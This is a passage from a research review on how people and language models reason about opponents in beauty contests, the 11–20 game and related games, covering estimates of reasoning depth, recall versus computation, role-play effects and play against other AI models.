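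Chen and colleagues tested this with their computers. Against human choices, 41% of students were at the same level in the ring games and the guessing games, but levels bunch together so much that chance alone would produce 40%. Against the computers, 38% were at the same level, compared with 33% by chance. Controlling beliefs therefore helped a little, though the result was just short of significance.

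People's rankings were more stable across games than their levels. When two students were picked at random, the one with the higher level in one game against computers also had the higher level in the other 41% of the time, and the order reversed 12% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the two students tied in at least one game. Against human choices, the figures were 34% and 13%. So some people reason further than others across games. But more than half of those at level 2 in the ring games against computers were at level 1 in the guessing games, so it makes little sense to call someone a "level-2 thinker" without naming the game.

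### Using these designs with language models

Some of the practical difficulties disappear with a language model. Jin's subjects played 24 games in a row, and the Barcelona students could not forget the tutorial once they had read it. An experimenter can give a model each version of a game in a fresh session, so it has no memory of the others and practice and order have no effect. Repeating the same version hundreds of times shows how much the model's choices vary. The replacement method is also easy to use, since the prompt can specify any opponent and any opponent's opponent.

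The tutorial needs more care because a model may treat an explanation that ends at 11 as a hint to answer 11. One check, suggested by the Barcelona experiment, is to give the same tutorial with several different opponents and see whether the change in the model's choice depends on who they are.

Experiments that vary the stakes are harder to adapt to language models. A student who earns 80 extra tokens takes home more money, but a model receives nothing. If a model's choice changes when the payoff in the prompt increases, we cannot assume that it reasoned more deeply because the game was worth more.

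The model may also have read these studies, and could then reproduce the human pattern from memory even in a game with new payoffs.

A model may also not believe what the prompt says about its opponent. The New York students could win real money against graduate students who had actually played. A model has only the text, and may take the opponent to be invented or assume that the experimenter wants the textbook answer. If its choice stays the same when the described opponent changes, we may therefore learn nothing about its capacity. Jin's design is less affected by this problem because it changes who sees which moves. The model still has to accept the rules and expect the last player to choose the highest payoff, but it does not need to believe that anyone is an expert.

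## How many steps language models can carry out when the opponent's depth is given

If a prompt states how deeply the opponent reasons, only one level of play is correct, and a model's moves become much better evidence of how many steps it can carry out. Early studies of language models mostly didn't specify the opponent's depth. They gave a model a standard game and fitted a level, or a value of τ, to its moves.

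### Estimates that leave the opponent's depth open

Kader and Lee asked six models for 100 separate answers to each version of the beauty contest and estimated τ, the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy. They also used the 11–20 game and a guessing game in which two players, with different multipliers and ranges, each try to hit a multiple of the other's number. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the figures describe older models. Most of the highest values came from o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model and the first of the "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The human values come from earlier experiments with different groups of people.

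| Game | τ for o1 | τ for people |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest, p = 2/3, 11 players | 4.42 | 0.00 |
| Same, p = 1/2 | 2.52 | 1.08 |
| Same, p = 4/3 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Same, p = 2/3, two players | 7.09 | 0.00 |
| Same, p = 2/3, number of players not stated | 3.43 | 3.01 |
| Guessing game | 2.84 | 1.78 |
| 11–20 game | 1.21 | 3.14 |

o1's estimated depth is seven steps in the two-player beauty contest but only one in another, a difference that is hard to believe. The two-player estimate is high because o1 nearly always answered 0, the best choice in that version. The fitted model treats 0 as the limit of infinitely many steps of reasoning, so it counts the single insight that the lower number always wins as many steps.

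With p = 4/3, the ladder runs 50, 66.7, 88.9 and then 100, the highest number allowed. The calculation is no harder than with p = 2/3, yet the other five models all scored 0.00. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly read about versions in which guesses go down, which would make the result a failure of recall. o1's result could also reflect an accurate belief about how people play. Nagel's players averaged 60 in this version, so the best number against them was about 80, less than two steps up the ladder.

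The human estimates are no more stable. Taken literally, they mean that people do not reason at all in a group of 11 but take three steps when they aren't told the group's size. The 0.00 in the first row is the estimate for Nagel's players, with a 95% interval of 0.00 to 1.09. When τ is 0, the model treats every guess as a noisy attempt at 50. Camerer and colleagues had estimated a τ of 1.1 for the same players. For Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, the estimate in the standard game is 4.00, with an interval of 0.00 to 4.23, so the data hardly constrain it.

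Kader and Lee also tested capacity more directly by telling each model what the other players had chosen and asking for the best response, 25 times per question. Every model passed in the beauty contests, so GPT-4 could take one step with p = 4/3 when it knew the other guesses, although its τ in that game was 0.00. In the guessing game, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 got almost all of these questions wrong, which points to a lack of capacity.

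In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models from the time of GPT-4o play one another in 15 small games, and fitted average reasoning levels of about 0.4 to 1.2 to them. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best whatever the other player does. Every level from 1 upwards defects, so that game can't distinguish deeper levels from level 1. The fitted levels rose for all six models when the prompt included a record of earlier rounds. A record gives a model information about its opponent but doesn't make a best response easier to work out, so the lower levels fitted without it probably weren't the models' limits.

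### A separate move for every level

Zhang and Sarkar avoid both problems by telling the model which level it faces and by using only games that give every level its own move. If a(k) is the level-k move, a game can identify levels up to K only if

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

Every game with a finite number of moves has a largest possible K, because the ladder must eventually repeat a move. If the ladder contains n different moves, K is at most n − 1. The prisoner's dilemma has two moves, so it can at best separate level 0 from level 1.

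In the five-player ring game Ring 11–20, each player picks a number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount. A player earns a bonus of 10 for picking exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and a bonus of 3 for picking exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A player at any higher level expects both neighbours to be one level below and compares three options.

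| Level | Neighbours pick | Pick 3 less | Pick 7 more | Pick 20 | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | not allowed | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | not allowed | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | not allowed | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 + 10 = 25 | not allowed | 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 + 10 = 22 | not allowed | 20 | 12 |
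| 7 | 12 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 19 + 3 = 22 | 20 | 19 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 + 10 = 26 | not allowed | 20 | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 + 10 = 23 | not allowed | 20 | 13 |

The best move at level 10 is 20, the same as at level 0, so the game can only distinguish levels 0 to 9. A model that simply subtracts 3 at every level will pick 8 at level 4, where the best move is 18.

The other three games adapt well-known ones, and each identifies levels up to 10. In the modified 11–20 game, requests start at 70 and fall by two at each level. In an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12, so bids start at 0 and rise by one at each level. In a demand game, the players claim shares of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the player with the smaller claim gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing.

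Claims in the demand game start at 20 and fall by one per level until they reach 11. The level-10 move is then 9 rather than 10, because against an opponent who claims 11, undercutting with 10 earns only 8, while claiming 9 earns the full 9. Below level 10, a model could do well in any of these three games by finding the first step and repeating it, so only the ring game tests whether it works out each new best response.

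### Telling the model which level it faces

The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct level of play ranged from 1 to 10. For levels 0 to 3, the prompt described the opponent in ordinary words. For example, it described a level-2 opponent as "moderately sophisticated" and said that this opponent believed the model was a basic strategist who best responds to naive players. From level 4 upwards, the prompt gave the level as a number, stated that each level best responds to the one below, and described level 0.

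Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with 20 trials for each opponent in each game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model made exactly the right move and, in brackets, the percentage in which it was within one level. The ring figures leave out level 10 because a pick of 20 could also be level 0.

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring 11–20 |
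|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 (95.5) | 92.5 (100.0) | 83.5 (94.0) | 86.0 (98.3) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 (99.5) | 91.0 (100.0) | 86.5 (89.0) | 86.7 (89.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 (96.5) | 87.5 (95.5) | 88.0 (89.5) | 71.1 (80.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 (99.0) | 54.0 (100.0) | 49.0 (91.0) | 41.1 (97.8) |

Repeated subtraction would give the right answer at only three of the nine ring levels (33%). Qwen and DeepSeek scored more than 85%, so they must have worked out at least some of the upward jumps. Gemma became less accurate at levels 9 and 10, which is the only sign in these results of a limit on how many steps a model can carry out.

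Sonnet was the weakest model when counting only exact answers. It played the correct level up to 4 and one level too low for the rest of the range. Its level still kept rising as the opponents got deeper, and against a level-9 opponent it played level 9, which takes nine best responses. A model that could not reason past level 4 would have stayed at that level.

To find the source of the errors, Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, copy out the sequence of moves each model wrote down in its reasoning. Opus did not see the opponent's description or the final answer. They then checked whether each move was a best response to the one before and whether the sequence had the right length. Sonnet's individual steps were correct, but it took the wrong number of them. The move it submitted also fitted the move it expected from its opponent. Sonnet therefore had the capacity to reason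 through the steps and acted on its belief about the opponent, but that belief put the opponent one level too low.

Sonnet's shortfall began when the prompts switched from verbal descriptions to numbered levels. Zhang and Sarkar note that their design cannot separate the effect of the change in wording from that of the increase in depth. The wording seems the more likely cause, because the shortfall did not grow as the levels got deeper. Running the deeper levels with verbal descriptions, or the shallow ones with numbers, would show which change was responsible.

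The models achieved these scores with a good deal of help. The prompt included instructions to act as rational game theorists and think step by step, and the numbered descriptions explained how the ladder works. A model that follows this procedure for ten steps might not use it unprompted. When Zhang and Sarkar replaced the description with a record of the opponent's past moves, accuracy fell sharply in two of the four games.

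Small differences between the models also mean little, since the 20 trials in each condition used the same prompt. When Zhang and Sarkar allowed for this, their margins of error typically became about four times as wide.

Even so, the results indicate that these models can carry out nine or ten steps in most of the games, and the experiment did not test enough steps to find a limit for Qwen or DeepSeek. Two of the four models are fairly small, with around 30 billion parameters, so larger ones can probably do at least as well. By comparison, only a quarter of Chen and colleagues' students reached level 4 in ring games against rational computers, although those games required more work at each step.

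### Unusual numbers and an unlabelled game

In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) told eight models their opponents' depth in three games. The models, which included o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now a generation or more old. Most could best respond to fairly deep opponents, and the reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Models that wrote more before answering were not more accurate.

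The games included the original 11–20 game and a beauty contest with p = 0.9 and guesses from 1,250 to 8,761, where remembering an answer such as 22 or 33 doesn't help. The midpoint is about 5,006, so the levels run 4,505, 4,054, 3,649, 3,284 and so on. It takes 13 steps to get close to the lowest number allowed.

The models did worse in this game than in the other two. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute this to arithmetic errors, because many more answers counted as correct when they accepted anything within 10% of the right number instead of 5%. But each level in this game is exactly 10% below the one before, so with the wider margin, a model that should have answered 3,649 would also pass if it took one step too many. Some of the improvement could therefore come from miscounted steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning gives some support for this, since it described 3,650 as level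 3 in one run and as level 2 in another.

The third game has no name or story. One player picks a letter from A to F, the other picks one from K to P, and a table gives the payoff, which is the same for both players.

| | K | L | M | N | O | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 27 | 96 | 39 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 77 | 56 | 22 | 18 | 84 | 30 |
| C | 72 | 63 | 41 | 81 | 48 | 77 |
| D | 73 | 37 | 26 | 82 | 24 | 92 |
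| E | 45 | 26 | 91 | 19 | 85 | 32 |
| F | 58 | 48 | 83 | 67 | 25 | 94 |

If level-0 players choose at random, the row player's best reply is C, which has the highest average payoff, and the column player's is K. A level-2 row player expects K and picks B, for a payoff of 77. By the same reasoning, the row player's moves for levels 1 to 6 are C, B, D, E, F and A. From level 7 on, they alternate between F and A.

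The game therefore meets Zhang and Sarkar's condition for levels 1 to 6, and the letters form no pattern that a model could extend. Level 7 repeats the level-5 move, so correct answers beyond level 6 are weaker evidence of depth.

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then ran the unusual beauty contest without stating the opponent's depth. Six of the eight models most often stopped at level 3 or 4, even though many had gone deeper when told to. In 37% of its runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled kept reasoning past the number it finally chose. In one run it went down to 3,285 and then back to 3,650, on the grounds that most players would stop at levels 1 to 3, so an estimate based only on its final number would have missed the extra step.

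### Do models compute a level or remember one?

These results could overstate what models can do if the models recall answers from their training data. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 for signs of recall by asking each one 100 times to reproduce the instructions of two games. The models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time with the beauty contest and almost never with the 11–20 game.

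The models also played the less familiar game badly. In 1,000 sessions each, all but GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 20 or 19, which are levels 0 and 1. By contrast, other researchers had found that language models matched or beat people in the beauty contest. This difference fits the idea that the beauty contest results came from memory. But some models had misread the rules. Two versions of Claude 3 thought that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more.

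*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection to tests that use famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma, whose solutions appear throughout the training data. It uses unnamed payoff tables instead, and Zhang and Sarkar cite it as evidence that performance drops dramatically without the famous names. Models trained on such tables solved a three-by-three game hidden inside a twelve-by-twelve one about 95% of the time when repeated elimination of bad moves removed the extra rows and columns. They failed when the extra payoffs were random. The models had evidently learned a method that carried over to larger tables, but only to those that elimination could reduce in this way.

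Teo makes a stronger claim, that training attaches a fixed level to each type of game and the model retrieves that level without working anything out. The beauty contest results from the Qwen 2.5 models support this only weakly. Guesses fell as the models got larger, but only after Teo excluded two of the six sizes. One was the largest, which always answered 44.44. The other, with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.91 when Teo compressed its weights to four bits and 39.16 at sixteen bits. By the usual count of reasoning steps, a guess of 0.91 is about ten steps deep, so compression made the model appear to reason extremely deeply.

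Teo's main evidence for retrieval comes from a different kind of game. Four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common pot, and each token paid in returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Since players get back less than they put in, a selfish player should pay nothing in a final round. The largest model paid in 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but it almost never cut its payment in a round the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that the model recognised the type of game and did not reason back from the end.

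That is a reasonable reading of these results, but a model that wants to cooperate would behave the same way. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger or newer models. Teo acknowledges that another study found larger models that do stop cooperating in the last round.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a theoretical paper with no new experiments, presents a more moderate version of the objection. It proposes that models retrieve solutions to well-known games but have to compute solutions to new ones. Reasoning models' depth would then be limited by their computing budget, the length of text they can handle and the patterns in their training data, whereas people's depth is limited by factors such as working memory and time pressure.

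Retrieval explains several of the older results well, including the models' poor play when p = 4/3, the gap between the beauty contest and the 11–20 game, and perhaps one model's answer of 44.44 at every temperature. It is a much weaker explanation for the results of experiments that state the opponent's depth. In the ring game, the payoffs were new and the right move changed with every level, yet Qwen and DeepSeek chose correctly more than 85% of the time. Recalling a single stored level for each type of game would have given the right move once in nine.

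A model that correctly applies a learned procedure to new payoffs is computing the answer, as a student does with long division. This holds even though the models may well have learned the procedure from textbooks and the prompts partly explained it. These results therefore count against the fixed levels in Teo's June paper and fit the earlier proposal that models compute when a game is new.

*Divergent Minds* also suggests further tests of the proposal. Experimenters could confirm that a game's payoffs do not appear in public training data, then present the game in at least five different wordings to see whether the answers stay the same. They could also vary a model's computing budget, which should change the depth it reaches if the budget is the limit. The finding that longer answers were no more accurate doesn't show whether it is, because it compares different models, not the same model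 with different budgets.

Memory could still affect play when the prompt doesn't specify the opponent's depth. A model trained on reports of many experiments with people may have learned that most people take one or two steps, and so play one step higher. Its low level would then reflect what it had learned about people, even if it could reason much further.

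## What models assume about human opponents

When a prompt identifies the opponents only as, for example, students or a conference audience, the model has to judge how they will play. Alekseenko and colleagues tested this with 16 beauty contests from five earlier studies of people. They described the original players in a prompt and had a model take the place of one of them.

The contests had 2 to 24 players and fractions of 1/2, 2/3 or 0.7. In two of them, the target depended on the median or the maximum guess instead of the average. Five models from 2024 and 2025 each gave 50 answers per contest, 4,000 in all. Each answer came from a new query that didn't mention a prize. Alekseenko and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* in 2025. The figures in an earlier draft differ because they came from older models.

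### Guesses by group

Some groups differed in their scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz like the one Jin used. The table gives the models' average guesses with p = 2/3. Groups had 18 members in the first two rows and 24 in the others.

| Opponents | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year economics students | 20.56 | 26.10 | 23.74 | 23.32 | 15.94 |
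| Conference audience | 15.34 | 20.52 | 21.58 | 7.38 | 0.72 |
| People with low test scores | 27.88 | 30.44 | 23.86 | 24.92 | 23.10 |
| People with high test scores | 8.48 | 8.60 | 19.38 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Every model guessed lower against the stronger group in each pair. The test scores had the same effect with p = 1/2, where GPT-4o's guesses averaged 22.76 against low scorers and 9.40 against high scorers. The conference result is a little harder to interpret because the paper describes the audience as game theorists in one table and as economists or psychologists in another.

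In three-player contests with p = 0.7, all five models also guessed higher against angry people than against people who were neither angry nor sad. Gemini and Llama almost always chose 0 against the latter group, averaging 0.04 and 0.02 respectively. They seem to have treated people with no stated weakness as perfectly rational.

The differences between groups are more reliable than the guesses. When Alekseenko and colleagues reworded the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's undergraduates rose from 22.24 to 33.52. When they turned the contest into a television show in which players put stones into a pot, Llama answered 0 every time in 10 of the 16 scenarios. The order of the groups mostly stayed the same after both changes, although the synonyms removed GPT-4o mini's small difference between high and low scorers.

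Smaller models did not adjust to their opponents in this way. With p = 2/3, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters guessed slightly higher against high scorers than against low scorers. The model with 70 billion parameters guessed about 5 points lower against high scorers, and the one with 405 billion guessed 32.10 against low scorers and 9.66 against high scorers. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that larger models play closer to the equilibrium, but the largest model's guess against low scorers was still far from it.

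### The two-player contests

Two of the scenarios had only two players, so 0 was the best choice whoever the opponent was. The models mostly played as if they were in a larger group. GPT-4o averaged 25.96 against a single first-year student and 26.10 in the group of 18. For each of the other models, these two averages were also within 3 points of each other.

Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to check all 500 explanations from these two scenarios for the argument that 0 is never worse than any other number. It found the argument in none of them. Choosing 0 because it is the Nash equilibrium did not count as making this argument.

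Their results don't fully support the conclusion that all the models failed to play the dominant strategy. Llama's answers averaged 0.88 against a member of the conference audience, and that average and the spread would fit 48 answers of 0 and two of 22. But its answers averaged 18.66 against a first-year student, so it apparently did not treat 0 as the best answer against every opponent. The slightly older o1 had done better in Kader and Lee's two-player contest.

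### Belief or role

The prompt describes the opponents and also places the model in their group, with the words "you possess the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education, etc." A model that faces people with low test scores is therefore told to be one of them.

Two explanations remain for the higher guesses. The model may believe that low scorers choose more or less at random, expect an average near 50, and so guess 33. Or it may be imitating someone who takes only one step of reasoning, which also leads to 33. Both explanations also predict a low guess against high scorers.

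*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares what models say in character with what they internally represent as true. A model that plays Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun, but role prompts changed these internal representations very little. By analogy, a model that plays a low scorer may still be able to take many steps of reasoning and may hold the same beliefs about people as it does without the role.

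Alekseenko and colleagues explain that people at a game theory conference know who they are, whereas a model needs to be told. Telling the model makes sense for their aim of simulating one of the original participants. But it makes the results poor evidence for another of their conclusions, that models see their competitors as more sophisticated than people do, because that conclusion is about what the models themselves believe.

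Two summaries of the study differ on the groups' role because each describes only half of the prompt. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, an announcement from the researchers' institution, presents the groups as the models' opponents. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, says the models were instructed to act as people with high or low scores.

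The paper prints one full answer, which GPT-4o mini gave in the two-player contest with a first-year student. The answer supports the belief explanation, since it refers to the students as "they" and predicts that they will choose by intuition or at random, averaging around 50. The model then calculates 33 and lowers its guess to 22 to allow for others reasoning the same way. But it justifies 22 as an estimate of the others' average, when it should be aiming for two-thirds of that average, so even this answer does not show a clear step from belief to guess.

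One of the study's robustness checks provides better evidence for the role explanation. Alekseenko and colleagues added a sentence that explicitly gave the model the same test score or mood as its opponents, and left the description of the opponents unchanged. If only beliefs about the opponents mattered, the guesses should have stayed the same.

| Guess against low scorers | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
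|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2, original prompt | 21.00 | 22.76 | 19.36 | 16.58 | 12.60 |
| p = 1/2, low score also given to the model | 23.30 | 23.94 | 21.36 | 23.82 | 24.84 |
| p = 2/3, original prompt | 27.88 | 30.44 | 23.86 | 24.92 | 23.10 |
| p = 2/3, low score also given to the model | 32.50 | 31.98 | 26.22 | 29.50 | 33.40 |

All ten averages rose, by a mean of about 5 points. GPT-4o's increases are small enough to be chance, but Llama's guess almost doubled when p = 1/2. Its guess against angry opponents also rose, from 10.06 to 23.52, when the prompt said that the model was angry too. Alekseenko and colleagues treat the results as stable because the range of averages across all scenarios hardly changed, but that range doesn't reflect these shifts.

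We can't tell from the check how much of the original effect came from role-play. The extra sentence repeats the low score, which may also have lowered the model's estimate of its opponents. The printed example also omits the question about which number the model will choose and why, so the two prompts differ in more than the assigned trait.

### A prompt that separates them

A cleaner experiment would describe the model and its opponents independently. For example, a model might guess 33 whether it faces low scorers or plays the role of one, and 10 whether it faces high scorers or plays the role of one.

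| Model's own score | Opponents' scores | Guess if only belief matters | Guess if only the role matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 10 | 10 |
| Low | Low | 33 | 33 |
| High | Low | 33 | 10 |
| Low | High | 10 | 33 |

Alekseenko and colleagues tested only the conditions in the first two rows, but the predictions differ only in the last two. A model that both held the beliefs and played the role would follow the min rule and guess 33 in both of those rows, since either shallow opponents or a one-step limit is enough to keep its guess at that number.

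To study belief alone, researchers could leave the model's own traits out of the prompt and ask the model to choose the number most likely to win. They could also tell it that its opponents had already chosen while playing among themselves, as in the replacement method from Barcelona.

A few existing prompts come close to this. The prompt in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* tells the model that it is playing against humans and asks how it would maximise its chances of winning, without giving it any human traits. The next section covers the paper's comparison with AI opponents. Teo used a contest with 18 players without specifying who any of them were, which would make a good baseline.

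We could also ask the model, in a separate session, what average it expects from the group. If p = 2/3 and the model predicts an average of 45 for low scorers but guesses 40 itself, its belief cannot explain the guess, because the best response to 45 is about 30.

Some evidence suggests that a model represents its own conduct separately from the conduct it expects of others. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found directions in the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B that correspond to the model's own generosity and to the generosity it expects from others. They then shifted the model's activity along each direction and asked it to predict another player's behaviour. Its predictions changed more when they used the direction for expectations. The study tested only one small model and examined generosity, not depth of reasoning, but the result suggests that a prompt could change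 the role a model plays without changing its beliefs about opponents.

### Do models overestimate people?

A study from HSE University reports that models overestimate the rationality of their human opponents, both first-year students and experienced scientists. Its main evidence is that the models usually guessed lower than the people had. But when p is below 1, a good guess should be lower than the average, so this comparison does not show what the models expected of their opponents.

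If we ignore the role and treat each guess as a best response, dividing the guess by p gives roughly the average the model expected. The table shows this estimate for the four 18-player contests for which the study reports a human average.

| Opponents | Actual average | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's undergraduates, p = 1/2 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 18.3 | 4.0 |
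| Nagel's undergraduates, p = 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.3 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 22.3 | 4.2 |
| First-year economics students, p = 2/3 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 23.9 |
| Conference audience, p = 2/3 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 11.1 | 1.1 |

In 11 of the 20 cases, the implied average is below the actual one, which means the model overestimated how deeply people reasoned. In the other 9, it underestimated them. Llama overestimated every group, while the other four models underestimated the first-year students. These figures are rough because the guesses changed so much with the wording, but they do not support a general claim that models overestimate people's reasoning.

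Asking models to predict people's choices avoids the confusion with role-play. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the option that pays most on average, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 when it reasoned step by step. Its predictions of monkeys' choices were less rational and closer to what people actually did.

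Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with the best-paying option fell to 0.28. Writing out its reasoning may therefore lead a model to assume that people reason the same way. The beauty contest prompt also included a request for an explanation, so it could have had a similar effect. But the result for gambles may not apply to the beauty contest, because gambles have no opponent and a model may have more information about how people play a famous game than about how they choose between gambles.

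How closely newer models match human play depends heavily on how they are asked. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used records of people playing seven economic games, including the beauty contest. They sampled each model's first-round moves many times and compared the spread with the human one. They also asked each model once to describe how the whole population would choose. The error below is how far a model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the human ones, on a scale of 0 to 100 and averaged over all the games.

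| Model | Error when sampled move by move | Error when describing the population |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |

These models evidently contain much more information about people than their sampled moves reflect. One likely reason is that the sampling prompt gives the rules of a game and requests a first-round move, so a model may choose its own move rather than predict a person's. In the beauty contest, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.6 Terra had the same error, 35.5. Both may have always answered 0, which would make each model's error equal to the average human guess. An experimenter who took those zeros as the models' predictions of human play would be badly wrong.

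### Where the picture comes from

A model could base its expectations of human opponents on published results, stereotypes about the group, or reasoning about the particular contest. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* lists four published averages for the two-thirds game: 36.73 in Nagel's laboratory, 25.47 among readers of the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*, 22.08 among readers of the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, and about 19 among readers of the *Financial Times*. The best replies to these averages run from about 13 to 24, so a model could use them to justify almost any guess in that range against "humans".

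Some of the models' guesses in the study by Alekseenko and colleagues look more like stereotyping than recall of earlier experiments. With 18 players and p = 2/3, all five models guessed higher against first-year economics students than against Nagel's undergraduates from various faculties. In the real experiments, the economics students guessed lower. The prompt for the two-player version describes the first-year students as having no formal training in game theory. If the prompt for the larger contest did too, that description may have influenced the guesses more than anything the models had read about the experiments.

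The original experiment with people found that anger led to worse play but found no such effect for sadness. Four of the five models nevertheless guessed higher against sad people than against the calm group, and Gemini guessed higher against sad people than against angry ones. This fits a general idea that emotional people think less clearly. Because the prompt mixes belief and role, the models could have applied that idea to their opponents or to the character they were playing. In either case, the result is some evidence of where their assumptions about emotional people come from.

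The evidence that models reason about the rules of the particular contest is mixed. Changing the fraction p from 2/3 to 1/2 lowers a one-step guess from 33 to 25 and a two-step guess from 22 to 12.5. Against Nagel's undergraduates, GPT-4o's average guess fell only from 22.01 to 20.42, as if it favoured numbers around 20 whatever the fraction. Gemini's fell from 14.86 to 9.17, closer to the drop the new fraction implies.

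Better tests would use cases where the possible sources of a model's assumptions predict different guesses. One test could describe a group whose published average contradicts its stereotype, as with the two groups of undergraduates. Another could add a relevant fact, for example that the first-year students spent last week's seminar on this game. A model that reasons about its opponents should then guess much lower, while one that relies on the label "first-year students" should hardly change its guess.

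New versions of the contest would make published numbers less useful to a model. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites the contest as a forecast of stock market sentiment or a streaming show's ratings, and varies the fraction, the range of numbers and the prize. Adding descriptions of the opponents to these versions would show whether a model's view of a group carries over to numbers it has not seen.

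Setting p above 1 would be an especially good test of whether a model reasons about its opponents. With p = 4/3, each further step of reasoning leads to a higher guess, so a model should guess higher against stronger opponents, whereas one that has only learned to associate clever people with low numbers would guess lower.

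## Play against other AIs and copies of the same model

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, by Kyung-Hoon Kim, compares how models play the two-thirds beauty contest against AIs and against humans. Kim gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three prompts that differed only in how they described the opponents: "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for a total of 4,200 answers. The prompts gave the model no human traits, so role-play complicates these results less than it does the results from prompts that describe human groups.

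The models had all come out by October 2025. The table shows the median guesses of seven of them.

| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim counts 21 of the 28 models as adjusting to their opponents. Across those 21, the median guess was 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models and 0 against AI models "like you". Twelve had a median guess of 0 against both kinds of AI, and the guesses of the other nine fell more gradually.

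### What the drop to 0 shows about capacity

When a model guesses 20 against people but 0 against AIs, a lack of capacity can't explain the 20. The model seems to have predicted that people would average about 30 and guessed two-thirds of that. Without the guess against AIs, the 20, which is close to level 2, could also have come from a model that can take only two steps.

The guess of 0 does not show how many steps of reasoning the model took, because it may have remembered that 0 is the equilibrium. Still, it had this lower answer available and didn't use it against humans. The evidence is weaker for models whose guesses fell by less. GPT-4o's drop from 22 to 15 is one level of reasoning, and a model could make it just by assuming that AIs guess a bit lower than people do.

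The guess of 20 was also sensible, because the best replies to the published human averages range from about 13 to 24. Whether 0 was sensible depends on which AIs were playing, which the prompt did not specify. When the prompt said the opponents were other AI models, the guesses of all 28 models averaged 8.6, so the target in a contest among them would have been about 5.8. Among the twelve models that usually chose 0, the average was 1.6 and the target would have been about 1.

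### Kim's case for self-awareness

Kim treats the pattern as a measure of self-awareness, defined as the capacity to adapt strategic reasoning to the type of opponent. The definition is behavioural, and Kim states that it does not cover consciousness. On this reading, 21 of the models are self-aware and rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

Part of this is well supported. Including the models that Kim set aside, 23 of the 28 guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans, and most of the exceptions were older or smaller models. There is also some evidence that guesses drop further against AIs "like you". Compared with their average guess against other AIs, 23 models guessed lower on average, four guessed higher and one guessed the same, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

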